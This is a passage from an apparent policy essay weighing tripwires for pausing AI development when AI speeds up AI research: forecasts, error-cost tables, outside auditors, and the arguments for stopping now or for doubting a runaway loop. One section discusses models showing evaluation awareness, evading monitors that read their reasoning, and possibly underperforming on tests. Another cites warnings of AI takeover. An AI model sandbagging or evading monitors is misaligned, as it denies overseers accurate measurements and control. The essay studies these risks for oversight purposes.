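The company that a trigger would stop usually has the best data for the forecast, and it may understate its progress. Brinsa (2026) describes a possible case in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Companies can also overstate progress. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold, it relied partly on what it expected from future models, and investors may welcome a forecast of rapid progress.

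Outside panels have no such stake, but they know less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies and governments to keep more of the systems that are best at research for their own use. A panel that sees only public models will forecast from a starting point that is months old. A panel's forecast also depends on who is on it. In the interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. The wording of questions can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on that panel after a reader pointed out an error in how it had framed one question.

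A prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price reflects its probability, would update daily, and traders would lose money on their errors. It might also reveal what employees know, though companies would probably forbid them to trade. The larger problem is that using the price as a trigger would change the outcome. If a price of 30% set off a pause, the pause would make the event less likely, so traders would lower the price in anticipation. The AI Futures Project avoids this by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. That is the right question for a trigger, but a market could not settle bets on it once a pause had begun.

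### Triggers set on a probability

Forecasters will almost never be certain that a dangerous level is less than a year away, so a trigger that requires certainty would fire too late. Requiring even odds would still leave a large risk. A company or government can instead choose in advance the probability at which it will act. If being unprepared would be ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, and preparation would prevent the harm, it should act once the chance exceeds 10%. A review or a security upgrade costs less than a pause, so it should have a lower threshold.

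The choice of forecaster still matters. In METR's pilot, a 10% trigger on a tripling of the pace of AI progress before 2029 would have fired on the experts' median of 20% but not on the superforecasters' 8%. Cotra's January forecast gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, exactly at the threshold of a 10% trigger. A 50% trigger for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would fire on Lifland and colleagues' November forecast but not on that of Mowshowitz, who puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

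Nobody can check such probabilities directly if the response works, because the event does not happen on the original schedule. Forecasters can still build a track record on questions that resolve sooner, such as next quarter's ECI record, the time horizon of the next model, or the speedup an outside evaluator will measure in six months. A company could give more weight to accurate forecasters, and widen its preparation margin if the group as a whole keeps predicting slower progress than occurs.

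## Combining the two triggers, or relying on neither

A company can both test its models and time its progress. It can respond when either trigger fires, wait until both have fired, or use one to prompt closer measurement and decide from the results. Some critics would use neither trigger. One group would stop development now without waiting for a signal, and another sees no runaway progress to guard against.

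### Three ways to combine the triggers

Davidson proposes that a company pause when it sees either of his warning signs, and either of the two indicators in OpenAI's Critical threshold is also enough to meet it. A company could instead require both signs before pausing. Davidson's rate condition already combines two requirements in a milder way, since it calls for a doubled pace and a plausible case that AI is the cause. In a third design, passing a level test leads only to closer measurement, such as staff trials and a review of code records. The company pauses if these show that AI has at least doubled the pace of software progress.

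The table applies the designs to four invented cases, in which progress speeds up either gradually or suddenly, because of either AI or human discoveries. In the gradual cases, the pace rises evenly from month 0 and reaches three times its old value at month 24. In the sudden cases, it triples at month 0. When AI is the cause, a model passes the level test at month 6 in the gradual case and just before staff receive the model in the sudden one. When human discoveries are the cause, the models fail the test. The rate trigger is Davidson's 18-month condition, and closer measurement takes two months.

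| Case | Either trigger | Both triggers | Level test, then measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, caused by AI | Month 6, at 1.5 times the old pace | Month 21, at 2.75 times | Month 14, at 2.2 times |
| Sudden, caused by AI | Before staff use the model | Month 9, too late | Month 2, at 3 times |
| Gradual, other cause | False alarm at month 21 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Sudden, other cause | False alarm at month 9 | No alarm | No alarm |

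Only the "either" design acts before a sudden acceleration, but it also raises two false alarms. Requiring both triggers avoids the false alarms but leaves the company at Davidson's danger threshold for nine months. The third design can avoid its two-month delay in the sudden case if the company runs Davidson's small staff trial before anyone else gets the model.

The results depend heavily on the level test. If the test is so easy that models passed it long ago, the "either" design fired before any acceleration. The "both" design becomes the rate trigger alone, so the rate trigger's false alarms return. The third design still works, because the measurements show that AI is not the cause.

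A test that is too hard has the opposite effect. If it demands a superhuman research scientist, the "either" design in effect relies on the rate trigger alone, the "both" design fires even later, and the third design starts measurements too late. A company that uses the third design should therefore choose an easy test, since it loses only some staff time if a model passes early. It could also keep the rate trigger as a backstop, in case a model speeds up research despite failing the test.

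### What the errors cost

The best design depends on how much worse a missed acceleration is than an unnecessary halt. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous acceleration has a 10% chance of beginning in the next year. Suppose also that the level trigger misses 10% of dangerous accelerations and fires falsely in 30% of years without one, while the rate trigger misses 30% and fires falsely in 10%.

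If these errors are independent, a company that responds to either trigger misses only 3% of accelerations (0.1 × 0.3) but has a false alarm in 37% of quiet years (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). Requiring both triggers swaps the two figures. If closer measurement is wrong 15% of the time in each direction, the third design misses 23.5% and fires falsely in 4.5%. The expected loss in a year is then

p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × C

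where p is the chance of a dangerous acceleration, m is the share of accelerations the design misses, f is its rate of false alarms, L is the loss from a missed acceleration and C is the cost of an unnecessary response. The table sets C at 26 weeks of lost progress, for a six-month halt, and tries three values of L. It adds a staged design, in which either trigger starts a two-week pause and an investigation, wrong 10% of the time in each direction, decides whether to halt. The last two rows cover companies that use no trigger.

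| Design | Loss if a miss costs 20 weeks | 200 weeks | 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger starts a halt | 8.7 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Both triggers start a halt | 1.4 | 8.1 | 74.7 |
| Level test, then measurement | 1.5 | 5.8 | 48.1 |
| Either trigger starts a short pause, then an investigation | 1.8 | 4.1 | 26.9 |
| No trigger and no halt | 2.0 | 20.0 | 200.0 |
| Halt now for six months | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |

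If missing an acceleration does less harm than a halt, requiring both triggers gives the smallest loss. If a miss loses about four years of progress, the staged design gives the smallest loss, and if it loses about 38 years, halting as soon as either trigger fires does. The staged design does best in the middle column because its investigation is accurate. If the investigation were wrong 15% of the time, the design's loss would be 5.5 weeks, barely less than the third design's.

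The assumption that the two triggers err independently is optimistic. They will often fail separately, because a badly chosen set of tasks does not distort the measured pace of progress. But one company may choose both the tasks and the baseline, and its errors may then be biased in the same direction.

### Short pauses and lasting halts

A response is justified when the chance of a dangerous acceleration is above C/(C + L), where C is the time lost to a needless response and L is the loss from failing to respond to a real acceleration. If L is 200 weeks, a six-month halt needs a chance of at least 11.5%, and a two-week pause needs about 1%. The staged design's triggers fire falsely about once every three years, so false alarms would take up 0.7 weeks a year on average with two-week pauses and almost nine with six-month halts. However, a two-week pause does not prevent the harm by itself,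 so it is worthwhile only if the company learns enough during it to take the right next step.

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems in 2026 and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That pause followed a series of security incidents, and cutting access was a specific remedy. A company that paused because research had sped up would have no such remedy and would have to decide whether its protections could cope with the faster pace.

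Davidson's list of protections suggests how large that task is. His most tentative proposal is that a company use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment research (making AI systems act as their developers intend) as on improving capabilities. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 12% of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI-driven research went to safety work, a figure Anthropic calls conservative. A company could reassign chips within days, but security that can stop a state takes far longer to build, so a company that had not prepared beforehand would face a long halt after a confirmed alarm.

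### Who reads the instruments

Any of these designs can fail if the company that would have to pause also does the measuring. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does its own certification. The company's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute for cybersecurity and Apollo Research for sandbagging, but none for self-improvement.

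The gap had narrowed by December 2026. METR has since evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol against the self-improvement threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of alignment by the UK institute and Apollo, and the UK institute's evaluation of how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model meets the threshold. In November it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for self-improvement, the first model it has released to do so, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings on self-improvement name no outside evaluator, but neither do those on cybersecurity.

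Anthropic has given outsiders more access but kept control over what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. To assess Anthropic's pace of progress, METR placed staff inside the company for 11 weeks, ending on October 29, and their combined time came to roughly 2.5 full-time posts, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

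Outside readers with this access have disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had said they had not. The difference matters because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to have better protection against theft and close monitoring of its AI development in place by that threshold. METR published its doubt almost four months after July 15.

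#### Favourable baselines

A company can also get the result it wants by choosing which models to include. METR's ratio for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A company could quote 1.4 to avoid a pause or 1.9 to impress investors. The choice of breakpoint changed Anthropic's April ratio even more.

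To remove its incentive to argue for a favourable trend line after the fact, a company could publish its baseline period, models and benchmarks before the results arrive. Where several choices are reasonable, it could have an outside evaluator calculate the trend under each and respond if, for example, at least half exceed the threshold.

#### Models that hold back

The model being tested may also distort the result. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make a low score on tests of research ability less reassuring, though they don't show that the model held back on such tests.

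Deliberate underperformance weakens a level trigger much more than a rate trigger. A model that hid its ability in tests but used it at work would speed up research, and the rate trigger would eventually fire. A model that also held back at work would not speed up research much. If research gets faster while test scores stay flat, a company should suspect that its tests understate the model's ability. Under a rule that requires both triggers, the company would not act in this case.

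#### Reporting and embedded auditors

Business Today reports that Anthropic has asked other companies to publish measurements comparable to its own, while conceding that no standard method exists and that it relies on AI to judge AI's work. Besides mandatory reports, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems lead in AI research ability or exceed some threshold of it, so the oversight would depend on a level trigger.

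An evaluation before internal use suits a level trigger, while an embedded auditor suits a rate trigger because the auditor can follow unreleased models month by month and start investigating the day the trigger is met. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to accept are separate from METR's assessment, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

Who should act on the measurements is a separate question. Davidson wants an outside organisation to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, partly because rivals who trust that organisation have less reason to rush. Chan and colleagues also suggest that countries agree on norms for reporting early warning signs to one another.

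### The case for stopping now

Some people reject all these designs because they think no alarm can be trusted to come in time. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI progress to nuclear fission. A reaction in a mass of uranium dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if each produces slightly more. Adding a little uranium can make the difference without changing anything about the individual neutrons.

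Human intelligence may have crossed a threshold of this kind. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. Researchers don't know which change mattered, so they cannot say how close AI systems are to a similar point. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have almost no time left.

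The fission comparison also supports the other side. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer, counted neutrons as it grew, and predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They could do this because they had a tested theory and could measure its constants. AI researchers have an equation for self-improvement, but their estimates of its main quantity, r, fall on both sides of 1. If they could measure the loop as well as Fermi's team measured neutrons, they could set a trigger just below the threshold. Until then, the objection is strong against any design that depends on locating the threshold, and weaker against one that fires at a level well below it.

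A commenter on the forum essay argues against waiting because each new model shortens the path to superintelligence, so a later pause would have to be more restrictive. The commenter also warns that companies and governments may not keep a promise to pause. Anthropic loosened its pause pledge in February 2026, which supports that concern, though OpenAI's pauses later that year show that companies sometimes do stop.

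Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from current evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Such a pause needs no trigger to begin, but ending it requires a test, which evaluators would have to judge as carefully as any level trigger.

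In the comparison of losses, an immediate six-month halt is better than halting when either trigger fires only if missing an acceleration would be as bad as losing more than about 94 years of progress. If the chance of a dangerous acceleration is 50% instead of 10%, the figure falls to about ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, which is a far greater loss than either figure. They would also want a much longer halt, which would lose more progress if they were wrong. The dispute is therefore mostly about how bad the outcome would be, which no trigger measures.

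By their own reasoning, understanding intelligence well enough to locate the thresholds would answer their case against waiting. Neither that understanding nor a slowing trend would change their main claim, because they hold that superintelligence would be just as deadly if it arrived slowly. Evidence against that claim would have to show that people can control systems more capable than themselves. Christiano's condition is real progress on alignment and security.

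### The case that there is no runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam, by contrast, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, further acceleration needs exponentially more money and computing power, and Naam saw no sign in September 2026 that progress had sped up. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

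Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the gap is much smaller and that the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

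Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data. METR's assessment two months later is evidence against his claim that progress had not sped up, but weaker evidence against his main claim about the strength of the loop. Smith says judging METR's report takes a lot of guesswork. To change Naam's conclusion, the companies would have to release figures on research spending and software efficiency that put the loop near the threshold. If progress kept speeding up while staff and computing power grew no faster, that would also count against him.

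Smith suspects that this is the wrong debate, because he thinks AI will probably become far more capable than people in most or all fields with or without an intelligence explosion. If he is right, a trigger that detects only self-sustaining progress would miss much of what matters, and a level trigger for dangerous abilities or a limit on speed would be more useful.

Even a sceptic has some reason to want a trigger. Suppose the chance of a dangerous acceleration is only 1% a year and missing one would lose 200 weeks of progress. Having no trigger then loses 2 weeks a year on average, while halting only when both triggers fire loses 1.5. Having no trigger is better only if the chance is below about 0.6%. At 1%, a sceptic should still reject halting when either trigger fires, because that would lose 9.6 weeks a year, almost all of it from false alarms.
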